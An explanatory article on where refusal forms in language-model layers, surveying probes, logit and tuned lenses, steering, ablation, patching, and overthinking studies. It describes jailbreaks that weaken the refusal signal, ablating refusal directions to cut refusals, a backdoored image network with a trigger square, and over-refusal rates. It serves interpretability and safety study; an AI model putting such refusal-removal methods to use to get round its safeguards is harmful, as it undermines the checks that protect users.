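# Where in a language model's layers refusal forms, and whether later layers overwrite it

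## Layers, refusals, and what it would mean to overwrite a decision

Developers train large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for help with harmful acts. A model produces a refusal the way it produces any other text, by passing numbers through a stack of layers, often a few dozen, and picking the next word from the last layer's output. Researchers can record the numbers at every layer and use them to study where a refusal forms and whether later layers can undo it.

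The question arises with Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major Indian languages. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) gave it harmful requests, each paired with a harmless near-copy, in English and five Indian languages. At layer 11 (the layers run from 0 to 18), the harmful requests differed from the harmless ones in nearly the same way in every language. The cosine similarity between the English difference and the Indian-language ones was 0.90, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Yet the model often answers requests in an Indian language that it refuses in English. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that this gap is not a failure to detect harm. Their conclusion is mostly fair, but the English difference also had a greater length (37.4 against 22 to 25), so weaker detection may partly explain the gap.

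Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, report a similar mismatch in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model from Meta. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 already registered as dangerous at layer 20 and still got a harmful answer. This count probably overstates the mismatch, because Li and Harris were studying variants of the model that skip some layers to save computation, and skipping layers can itself lead to harmful answers. In one variant, it raised the rate of harmful answers on one set of harmful prompts from 8% to 42%.

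In both cases, a usable signal existed partway through the layers, but the model did not refuse. Explaining how this can happen requires some detail about what a layer does.

### Tokens, layers and the running sum

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model that the blog post *Representation Engineering for Jailbreak Analysis* takes apart, every token gets 1,536 numbers and passes through 28 layers. A layer has two modules. Attention brings information from earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, is a small network that works on one token's vector and, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains, has no access to any other. (Sarvam-30B is a "mixture of experts":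 in most layers it has 128 alternative MLPs, and each token goes through six of them.)

Neither module replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the accumulating vector the residual stream, and the name has stuck. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as a sum:

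$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ are the updates from layer $k$'s attention and MLP modules, and $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. The formula omits the rescaling before each module.

In "the muddy bank", the starting vector for "bank" is ambiguous between a riverside and a place that lends money. An attention module uses information from "muddy" to add an update that moves the vector towards the riverside meaning. The starting vector remains as one term of the sum.

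After the last layer, the model rescales the stream once more and multiplies it by a matrix that gives each token in its vocabulary a score. It turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the stack again for the next one. At this level, a refusal is just high scores for the tokens of an opening such as "I'm sorry" and then for the tokens that continue the refusal.

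Safety training raises those scores. In supervised refusal training, developers pair harmful requests with a refusal as the target text and adjust the model's weights until that text becomes likely. In preference optimisation, they compare two replies to the same request and adjust the weights to favour the better one. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the standard defences, along with newer methods that reshape the internal vectors directly. The standard methods score only the model's output and do not specify which layer should produce the refusal, so researchers have to locate it by experiment.

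Safety training can also fail in two opposite ways. A model may comply with a jailbreak, which is a prompt built to make it answer a request it would normally refuse, or it may refuse a harmless request, which is called over-refusal. In tests by Li and Harris, the full Llama-3-8B-Instruct did both. It gave harmful answers to 8% of the harmful requests in WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak-style prompts, and refused 22% of the harmless ones.

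### Depth and position

The model builds a separate residual stream for each token, so its internal state is a grid with two axes, depth and position. Depth is how far through the layers a computation is. To compare models of different sizes, researchers often use relative depth, which runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. Position is which token of the prompt or answer the stream belongs to. "Late" can refer to either axis, and people often confuse the two. For example, Qi and colleagues argued in 2025 that safety training is only "a few tokens deep", meaning it is concentrated in the first few tokens of the answer. Their claim is about position and leaves open which layers are involved.

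Token position matters a good deal for refusal. Chat software adds a few formatting tokens after the user's words, and Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the residual stream before and after them. At the last token of the user's instruction, requests cluster by whether they are harmful. At the last formatting token, they cluster by whether the model will refuse, so a harmful request that the model will answer is grouped with the harmless ones. Removing the formatting tokens made the model refuse much less often. Some of the processing that leads from harmfulness to refusal therefore happens across token positions, and a study of a single position can miss it, however many layers it covers.

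*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes recognition from refusal writing. Recognition means that a layer contains information separating harmful from harmless requests. Refusal writing is a change to the residual stream that makes refusal words more likely relative to compliance words. In six models that write out their reasoning before they answer, recognition was present throughout the reasoning, but refusal writing stayed weak until answer onset, the position just before the first visible token of the answer, and then jumped.

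Layer and token position also interact. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction, which is the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests at the end of the user's instruction. They computed a refusal direction the same way at the formatting tokens that follow, where adding it induces refusal and removing it reduces refusal. The two directions were most similar around layer 12 and diverged between layers 20 and 28. Chua and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks hide the harmfulness signal while the model processes the prompt, but the signal reappears in the residual stream as the model writes its answer.

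### Dilution, opposition and non-use

Suppose a middle layer adds an update to the residual stream that marks the request as harmful. Elhage and colleagues point out that information in the stream persists unless a later layer actively deletes it. The signal can still fail to produce a refusal in several ways. "Overwriting" is a loose word for all of them, but they need different fixes.

One is dilution: the signal stays the same size while everything around it grows. The stream does grow. The post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* measured an average increase in length of about 4.5% per layer in GPT2-XL, an older model with 48 layers, which compounds to roughly a factor of eight. Because the model rescales the stream before each module reads it, what counts is the signal's share of the total, and an update from the first layer would keep about an eighth of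 its original share by the end. (Position has its own kind of dilution. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) shows that the prompt's share of attention shrinks as the answer gets longer, which could happen even if nothing faded between layers.)

The same growth makes it harder for late layers to overwrite earlier ones. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple example. If $L$ layers each add an update of length 1 in unrelated directions, the sum has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$, and the next layer needs an update of about that length to overwrite it. After 25 layers, that is five times the usual size. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports a consistent pattern in real models, where updates become much smaller relative to the stream around the middle of the stack. *SiameseNorm* (2026) calls this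 handicap of the deep layers the "dilution problem". Late layers can compensate with larger updates, and sometimes do, but complete erasure shouldn't be assumed.

In opposition, a later module shrinks the signal by adding an update that points against it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of modules that clear space this way, reading information in and writing out its negative. The cosine between an update and the existing stream gives a rough test. A positive value suggests that the update strengthens what is there, a value near zero that it adds something new, and a negative value that it erases. A module can also leave the harm signal alone and suppress the refusal words. Kompella and Mahajan found an attention module that does this in the last layer of Sarvam-30B.

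In non-use, the signal arrives intact but nothing turns it into a refusal. Later modules can read any signal a component adds to the stream, as *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) points out, but they don't have to. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations, can detect information that the model never acts on, and Barez and colleagues warn against treating readable information as evidence of use. Some jailbreaks look like non-use. Zhao and colleagues found prompts that reduce the refusal signal while leaving the harm signal largely in place.

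Let $u$ be the unit vector in the harm direction. The size of the signal at layer $\ell$ is then $u \cdot h_\ell$, and its share is that size divided by the length of $h_\ell$. In the simplest version of each case, the measurements would be as follows.

| | Size of the signal | Share of the stream | What should bring the refusal back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | holds | falls | enlarging the harm signal in late layers |
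| Opposition | falls at a particular module | falls | weakening that module |
| Non-use | holds | holds | changing the later modules so that they respond to the signal; enlarging it does little |

In a real model, later layers may re-encode the same information in another direction. Measuring along a fixed $u$ would then suggest that the information had been lost when it hadn't, so researchers usually fit a new probe at each layer.

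Results from Sarvam-30B show how hard the cases can be to separate. Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction to the stream at layer 10 and tracked the refusal words with the logit lens, which passes an intermediate layer's state straight to the final output step. The intervention raised the log-probability of those words by 1.70 at layer 10. The gain fell to 0.62 by layer 14, and at the output the log-probability was 1.31 lower than without the intervention. Dilution alone would shrink the gain towards zero, so the change of sign suggests that later modules responded to the added signal in a way that favoured other words, though it does not show which modules did so. When they added the same direction again at every token the model generated, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, so the signal could produce refusals when it was added at enough positions.

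### Two rival pictures

On the suppression picture, refusal forms in early layers and late layers suppress it. Earlier work on "overthinking" describes a similar effect, in which a network has the right answer at an intermediate layer and loses it by the last. *First Token Matters* (2026) reports that in models that reason before answering, the deep layers rank refusal openers such as "Sorry" lower and "Okay" and "Alright" higher. This happens whether or not the model goes on to refuse, so it cannot be what determines whether the model refuses, even though it looks like direct evidence of suppression. It also happens at the start of the reasoning, where "Okay" may just be how these models begin to think a request over.

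On the late-writing view, the model recognises harm early but writes the refusal only in late layers, so there is no early refusal to suppress. When the model fails to refuse, the refusal was either never written or written too weakly. The broadest support comes from Weng and colleagues, who compared 18 models before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The models could already recognise harm before this training, and their recognition did not systematically improve. Refusal writing by the MLPs grew in all 18, and the typical share of it that occurred in the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes a matching progression in Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, from features that respond to content to features for apologies and warnings at layer 31 of 42.

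One result fits poorly with the view that refusal is written only in late layers. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied the weights of layer 8 from a safety-trained 7-billion-parameter model into its counterpart without safety training. Layer 8 is less than a third of the way up the model, but transplanting it alone produced at least about half as many refusals as transplanting the whole block of layers containing it. The transplanted layer may have strengthened a signal that the unchanged later layers then turned into a refusal, which would be consistent with late writing. In a second pair of models, transplants from the same block produced almost no refusals.

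If late layers suppress refusal, a model that stops early or skips them should refuse more, whereas if they write refusal, it should refuse less. Finding no change would be weak evidence either way, because models can have redundant layers. The post *Refusal is redundantly distributed not localized* reports that no single layer is necessary for refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. A single layer can also both suppress and write refusal. The last layer of Sarvam-30B contains both the attention module that pushes refusal words down and the component that writes refusal most strongly in the model.

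## How researchers read a model part-way through

Researchers need measurements from inside the model to choose between the suppression picture and the late-writing picture, but each method has a flaw that can produce misleading evidence for one or the other. Probes, lenses, directions and logit attribution only read the residual stream. Ablation, steering and patching change it and measure the effect on the output, so they can test whether the model uses what the reading methods find.

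### Linear probes

To build a linear probe, a researcher runs labelled prompts through the model, saves the residual stream at one layer and one token position, and fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h_\ell + b)$$

comes out near 1 for harmful prompts and near 0 for harmless ones. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model's own weights stay fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for image classifiers, where they found that the classes became easier to separate with every layer.

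The usual score for a probe is AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher value of $p$ than a random harmless one. Suppose three harmful prompts get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful prompt has the higher value in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Because AUC depends only on the order of the values, two layers with the same AUC can carry signals of very different sizes.

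A high AUC in an early layer is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, trained probes to sort harmful prompts into ten categories, such as violence and harassment, from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers. The average AUC was 0.937 at layer 22 and 0.903 at layer 0, the first. A control with shuffled labels scored 0.497, so the probes were not just fitting noise. But one layer allows little processing of a request's meaning, and the probes were probably detecting vocabulary typical of each category. The blog post *harmfulness directions in olmo* warns more generally that AUC often misleads when the test prompts resemble the training prompts, because a linear direction can exploit wording or sentence structure. Testing on prompts from a different source is a better check.

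A probe's weights come from the researcher's labels, so even when it finds the right information, a high score is not evidence that the model uses that information. A low score doesn't show that the information is missing, either. Kompella and Mahajan trained a probe to tell which of six languages a prompt to Sarvam-30B was in. It was right 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18. Guessing would be right 17% of the time. Since the model couldn't have recovered the language from nothing, it must still have held the information at layer 11, either in a form that a linear probe reads badly or at other token positions. A dip in a harm probe's accuracy could have the same explanation.

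Results also depend on whether the probe reads a module's update or the whole stream. Weng and colleagues compared the AUC of the stream just before and after each module. MLP updates carried information about harm, but adding them to the stream did not make harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate, perhaps because the stream already contained that information.

### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no training. The residual stream has the same number of entries at every layer, so the model's final output step can run on any of them. Let $F_k$ be the whole update from layer $k$, $\mathrm{Norm}$ the final rescaling and $W_U$ the output matrix, whose token scores are called logits. Starting from layer $\ell$, the model's real output is

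$$\text{logits} = \mathrm{Norm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{k>\ell} F_k\Big]\,W_U$$

and the logit lens leaves out the sum:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{Norm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

The reading is what the model would output if all its remaining layers added nothing.

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the lens in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, using GPT-2. Very early layers often gave nonsense, later ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and the readings then converged on the final prediction. After the words "model with 175", the top guess partway through was "million", which later layers replaced with a comma. Since later layers normally replace intermediate guesses, a refusal word can rise and then fall without any special safety mechanism. The lens can also miss information. In a passage where the next word was clearly a repeat of "plasma", the word ranked low until the last few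 layers, although the model must have been carrying the information needed to produce it. *PatchLens* (2026) states more generally that later layers may overwrite a top-ranked token, and that information the model relies on may never appear as one.

Lens readings from early layers are the least reliable because training fits $W_U$ only to the last layer's vectors. Nostalgebraist imagined a model in which each layer rotates the vector before processing it. This model could produce the same outputs as GPT-2, but its lens readings would be meaningless. Such rotations are less likely when each layer adds its update to a shared stream, but layers could still make smaller changes to how the vector encodes information.

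*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that in two models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. It also rated some words too high and others too low on average. This bias was 4 or 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large model from one family. If the lens underrates "sorry" in middle layers, refusal will seem to form late regardless of when it does. Comparing harmful with harmless prompts at the same layer removes some of this bias.

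Some researchers avoid the early layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, uses readings from only the last ten layers. It treats them as a sign of what is decodable and makes no causal claim. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* reports that readings in Llama 3.1 70B begin to converge on the final prediction only around the middle layers.

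Another limit, at every depth, is that a lens scores words, and a word can have several meanings. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) gives the example of a prompt about a software crash, where the lens ranks "bug" above "insect". Both senses of "bug" share one row of the output matrix, so researchers cannot use the score to tell them apart. "Sorry" is ambiguous in the same way, since it can open a refusal, a condolence or an apology for a mistake.

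### When "sorry" takes the lead

Howard and colleagues applied the logit lens to 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all of which opened with "I'm sorry, but I". They tracked the rank of "sorry" and of the word that begins the actual refusal, such as "cannot". The model's blocks are numbered 0 to 27.

| Block | "Sorry" ranks first | First word of the refusal proper ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
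| 22 | 14 of 17 | 10 of 17 |
| 27 (last) | 17 of 17 | 15 of 17 |

All 17 instances of "sorry" first reached the top rank at block 22 or 23, a relative depth of 0.81 to 0.85. This is consistent with the word being written in late layers.

Howard and colleagues warn that the result shows when particular words become the leading prediction and does not locate a causal decision point. The set-up supports this warning. "Sorry" is the third token of the answer, so the model had already written "I'm" when they took the reading, and it may have settled on refusing a token or two earlier. A signal at block 18 could also make "sorry" almost inevitable through its effect on later blocks, even if the lens does not yet decode it as "sorry". All 17 cases ended in refusal, so the sample could not include a case where late layers suppressed "sorry" enough to prevent a refusal.

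### Tuned and Jacobian lenses

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct for changes of format between layers. It gives each layer a "translator", a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$, to apply before the output step:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

They trained each translator on ordinary text to make the reading match the model's final output as closely as possible. The resulting lens was much less biased than the logit lens and worked on models where the logit lens had failed. They also checked whether the lens depends on the same features as the model. At layer 18 of a small model, Pythia 410M, they erased one direction at a time and measured the change in the lens reading and in the model's output. Directions that had a larger effect on the lens reading also tended to have a larger effect on the model's output, with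 a rank correlation of 0.89.

The training target creates a problem for questions about depth, though, because a translator scores well by predicting the final output, whether or not the layer has computed it yet. Suppose a harm signal at layer 10 is reliably followed by a refusal that the model writes at layer 25. A translator could learn to turn the harm signal into "sorry", and the refusal would seem to exist at layer 10. This confusion between recognizing harm and refusing is what makes the suppression picture tempting. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports a related effect, in which the tuned lens tended to skip ahead to the answer on prompts that require unspoken intermediate steps.

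Their alternative is the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measure how a small change in the stream changes the final layer's stream at the same and later token positions, and average the result over a thousand prompts. This gives a matrix $J_\ell$, which takes the place of all the remaining layers:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The softmax turns scores into probabilities. If $J_\ell$ changes nothing, the formula reduces to the logit lens. However, the output is interpreted differently. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the method to compare how models recognise danger, explains that the output shows content the model could put into words later, not a prediction of the next token. "Danger" near the top of the list would therefore be a sign that the model recognises danger, but would not imply that a refusal is under way.

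The Jacobian lens is also informative only in some layers, which Barez and colleagues put at about 38% to 92% of the depth of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readings from earlier layers are noisy, and those from later layers mostly show what the model is about to output. The method is new, and one post, *J-lens, a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports trouble reproducing it on that older model.

### Difference of means and dilution

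Lenses need a word to look for. A difference-of-means direction needs only two sets of prompts. It is the difference between their average activations at a given layer, scaled to length 1:

$$r_\ell = \mu_\ell^{\text{harmful}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat r_\ell = \frac{r_\ell}{\lVert r_\ell\rVert}$$

The projection $\hat r_\ell \cdot h_\ell$ then measures how far any new prompt lies along that direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) made this the standard way to find a refusal direction, and *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) uses the same method. Researchers can also flag prompts whose projection exceeds a threshold. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) sets the threshold two standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, so that about 97.5% of them are not flagged.

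The subtraction keeps everything that differs between the two sets, including length, topic and tone. Kompella and Mahajan reduced these unwanted differences by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless near-copy.

The layer a paper reports for its refusal direction also needs careful interpretation. Researchers usually compute a candidate direction at every layer and several token positions, then keep the one that performs best. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), this was the direction whose removal best prevented refusal without disturbing the model's output too much. It came from layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 11 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B. These are the layers where intervention works best, which may be well before the model writes a refusal. A direction that separates two groups may also have no influence on behaviour. Kompella and Mahajan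 found a direction in Sarvam-30B that cleanly separated refusals from compliant answers, but adding it produced a refusal in at most one of five trials.

Dilution is also a problem when researchers compare projections across layers. In an invented example, a vector has a harm component of 3 and a total length of 5, so its cosine with the harm direction is 3/5, or 0.6. Several layers later, the harm component is 6 and the total length is 60, so the cosine is 0.1. A researcher who plotted the projection could report that the model grew more certain of the harm, while one who plotted the cosine could report that late layers suppressed the harm signal.

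The final normalisation determines how much the fall matters. Its common form, ignoring some learned scaling, rescales every vector to length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries. With $d = 100$, that length is 10. Suppose also that each unit of harm left after rescaling adds 0.5 to the score of "sorry".

| | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Harm component | 3 | 6 |
| Length of the vector | 5 | 60 |
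| Cosine | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Harm component after rescaling | 6 | 1 |
| Points added to "sorry" | 3 | 0.5 |

The raw signal doubled, but its effect on the output fell sharply. The model exponentiates scores to get probabilities, so adding 3 points to the score of "sorry" multiplies its odds against an unaffected word by about 20, while adding 0.5 points multiplies them by only about 1.6.

Rescaling alone, however, cannot change which token ranks first, because it multiplies every token's score by the same factor. "Sorry" loses first place only if later layers have added something that favours another word. In the later vector, a component of 12 would outweigh the harm signal if it favoured "Sure" at the same rate as the harm signal favours "Sorry", although it is only a fifth of the vector's length.

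*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that changing a stream's direction affected behaviour more than changing its length. That makes cosine the better guide to influence, but a falling cosine does not show that any layer acted against the signal. Reporting both measures avoids this confusion. A large component common to all prompts can also dominate cosines, so *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) subtracts each layer's average vector first. These details matter for Hoffend's (2025) study of Llama-3.1-70B, which compares prompts by cosine distance, so dilution could account for part of any fall in the later layers.

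### Direct logit attribution

Since the final stream is a sum of updates, a researcher can also divide a token's score among the modules that contributed to it. This is direct logit attribution, which *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces to the residual-stream analysis of Elhage and colleagues. If $w_t$ holds the output weights for token $t$, and $s$ is the final normalisation's divisor, fixed at its value in the actual run, then

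$$\text{logit}(t) = \frac{1}{s}\Big(w_t\cdot h_0 + \sum_k w_t\cdot \mathrm{Attn}_k + \sum_k w_t\cdot \mathrm{MLP}_k\Big)$$

Each term measures how much one module directly raises or lowers the token's logit. Weng and colleagues' refusal-writing score is similar. It compares lens readings of refusal and compliance words before and after each module.

The method misses indirect effects. A module can contribute nothing to "sorry" itself and still supply the signal that makes a later module write it. Near the output, researchers can also mistake partial cancellation for suppression, because later modules can read an earlier update and compensate for it. In Sarvam-30B, Kompella and Mahajan found that the MLP module in layer 17 contributed −3.0 to the refusal words, the one in layer 18 contributed +2.5, and layer 18's attention contributed −2.0. These large opposite contributions may partly be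 an update and the compensation for it, but someone who looked only at layer 17 would conclude that it strongly suppresses refusal.

As a check, they multiplied each module's activation by the sensitivity of the final score to that activation, which accounts for effects through later layers. Layer 17's contribution was now close to zero, but layer 18 still had two large opposing terms, +9.5 from its MLP module and −8.9 from its attention. The opposition inside layer 18 is therefore better supported than the apparent suppression in layer 17, though the second method is itself an approximation, exact only for small changes. In another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, attention seemed to play almost no part under direct attribution, but the sensitivity check revealed a strong opposing module.

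### Ablation, steering and patching

Causal tests change an activation, let the remaining layers run and look at the result. To ablate a direction, the researcher subtracts the stream's component along it:

$$h' = h - (\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r$$

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) applied this to harm directions learned by probes. It removed the direction at a single layer, typically between 14 and 18, and tested the models on 200 jailbreak prompts they normally refused. Refusals fell substantially in both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct. This is evidence that the models use the direction, which a probe cannot show.

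Setting a component to zero can itself disturb the model. If ordinary prompts average 4 along a direction, zero is an unusual value, and the later layers may malfunction for reasons unrelated to harm. Belrose and colleagues used two gentler methods. Mean ablation sets the component to its average over many inputs, and resampling ablation copies it from another input chosen at random.

Steering instead adds a direction to the residual stream, so that $h' = h + \alpha \hat r$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Steering experiments need a control because adding any vector of that size could change the model's behavior. In Kompella and Mahajan's steering of Sarvam-30B, the added vector was about 27% as long as the residual stream vector. A random vector of the same length produced refusals in about 13% of cases, compared with 65% for the harm direction, so perhaps a fifth of the effect came from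 disturbing the model rather than from the direction itself. Successful steering shows only that later layers can respond to the direction at that strength, which the signal may never reach on ordinary prompts.

In activation patching, the new values come from a second run of the model. A researcher might save the layer 12 activations from a harmful prompt and insert them while the model processes a harmless one. If the model then refuses, those activations were enough to cause a refusal. Repeating the swap at different layers and token positions shows where the activations have this effect. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* uses a method of this kind to follow refusal across layers and positions.

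A patch can be much narrower than a whole layer. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the Jacobian lens showed "Soccer". They replaced the "Soccer" component with an equal amount of "Rugby", left the rest of the stream unchanged, and the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps moved the new item into the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials, which indicates that the lens had picked out something the model used.

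Patching can also test whether one module's effect passes through another. Weng and colleagues altered attention updates, which shifted the final refusal reading, then reset the later MLP updates to their original values. This shrank the shift substantially, and by more than resetting later attention updates did, so the later MLPs must have been passing on much of the change.

Patching results are easy to overinterpret when researchers want to know which layer produces refusal. Inserting a full layer state transfers the source prompt's topic and wording as well as its harmfulness, and can create a mixture that the model would never produce by itself. A successful patch at layer 12 does not show that layer 12 added the signal, because the residual stream at that point also contains every earlier update. To find the layer responsible, researchers have to patch individual updates and leave the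 rest of the stream unchanged.

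## Networks that are right early and wrong late

The idea that later layers can spoil a good intermediate result comes from image recognition. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) attached extra classifiers partway through networks and found many pictures that these classified correctly but the full network got wrong. They called this overthinking, referring to the network's depth. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) uses "harmful overthinking" differently, for a model that reaches a correct answer in its written reasoning and then abandons it.

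### Classifiers in the middle of the network

Kaya and colleagues added six small classifiers to each network, after about 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of its computation. In one version of the method, they froze the original network and trained only the added classifiers, so the network's final predictions did not change. As with linear probes, a correct intermediate prediction does not show that the network itself had reached that answer.

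Let $y$ be the correct class, $\hat y_i$ the prediction of the $i$-th added classifier and $\hat y_{\text{final}}$ the network's own output. Overthinking is destructive when

$$\hat y_i = y \neq \hat y_{\text{final}}$$

for at least one $i$. It is merely wasteful when the early prediction is right and the final one is too.

VGG-16, a standard network, misclassified 41% of the images in Tiny ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes. For about two-fifths of these errors, or 16% of all images, at least one of the added classifiers had been right. Across the networks and datasets, that share of errors was as high as 50%. If VGG-16 could always stop at a correct prediction, its accuracy would rise from 59% to 75%.

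That ceiling is generous, because it counts an image as correct if any of seven predictions is right. The best single added classifier scored 59.3%, against 58.6% for the full network. A practical rule, which stopped at the first prediction above a confidence threshold, reached 60.4% at most. When an earlier prediction was right but the final one was wrong, confidence in the earlier prediction was low (about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct predictions), so the rule tended not to stop there. The first classifier was right on only 24% of images, which means that the later layers corrected far more predictions than they spoiled.

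The effect was much larger in a VGG-16 with a backdoor, which Kaya and colleagues also studied. An attacker had trained the network to label any picture with a small white square in the corner as a dog. On pictures with the square, the fourth classifier was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the final output 12%. Stopping at the first confident prediction restored accuracy to 84%. The late layers did overwrite a usable result in this network, but the attacker had trained them to do so.

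### False demonstrations

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) looked for the same pattern in language models. They used few-shot prompts, which show the model several labelled examples before the input it has to label. In the misleading version, they rotated the labels, so every business story might be labelled "Sci/Tech" and every science story "World". They tested 11 models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters on 14 datasets, including sentiment, hate speech and news topics.

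GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, was 28 points less accurate with 40 false examples than with 40 true ones. The model was copying the pattern and not just getting confused, since on tasks with more than two labels it chose the rotated label about twice as often as it had without examples.

The researchers then used the logit lens to read a prediction from every layer. In the early layers, accuracy was similar with true and false examples. After what they call a critical layer, it kept rising with true examples and fell with false ones. This split came between layers 13 and 14 of 28 in GPT-J on all but two datasets, and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B, depending on the dataset.

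To find which modules were responsible, Halawi and colleagues set the output of the late layers to zero, then did the same for only the attention or only the MLPs in those layers. The table gives average accuracy after false examples, in percent, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

| Model | Full model | No late layers | No late attention | No late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
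| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |

Most of the evidence that late attention causes the errors comes from GPT-J, where removing late attention recovers all of the benefit of stopping early and removing late MLPs recovers almost none. GPT2-XL shows a smaller effect of the same kind, and the differences in GPT-NeoX are too small to interpret. With true examples, stopping early lowered GPT-J's score by only 1.5 points.

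"Right early" also overstates GPT-J's accuracy in the earlier layers. When cut off at layer 16, the model scored 47.7% after false examples and 64.0% after true ones, so the false examples had already lowered its accuracy considerably by that point. The pattern also varied with the prompt format. On one sentiment dataset, accuracy rose and then fell for only ten of fifteen formats.

### How a false induction head copies a label

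An attention module contains several heads that work in parallel, each bringing in different information from earlier tokens. An induction head finds earlier text that resembles the current text and copies what came next. Halawi and colleagues argue that some heads in late layers copy wrong labels this way, and call these heads false induction heads.

The toy task sorts objects into plants, sports and animals. If the prompt labels "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" as "sport" and then asks about "beet", a false induction head attends to the labels that followed the other vegetables and raises the score of "sport". It has to match "beet" with the other vegetables by meaning, which may be why such heads appear only after earlier layers have computed each word's meaning.

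The researchers ranked heads by how selectively they attend to these labels:

$$\mathrm{PM} = \sum_{\text{same class}} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{\text{other classes}} a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the head's attention to the label of example $i$, and $K$ is the number of classes. With three classes, a head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels of vegetables and 0.2 on the other labels scores $0.6 - 0.2/2 = 0.5$. A head that spreads its attention evenly over equally common classes scores zero.

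Removing the five highest-scoring heads from GPT-J, about 1% of the total, shrank the gap between accuracy after true examples and accuracy after false ones by an average of 38.9% on the 14 real datasets, even though the heads had been chosen using only the toy task. Accuracy after true examples fell by about 1.3 points, and removing five random heads had little effect. The five heads also raised the false label's score by 6.5 more than the correct label's, while the difference for random heads was roughly zero.

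About three-fifths of the gap remained, so other components must contribute. These may include MLPs, despite the table above. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in Pythia-70M, a very small model, removing the MLP in the same layer as the strongest induction head damaged copying more than removing the head did.

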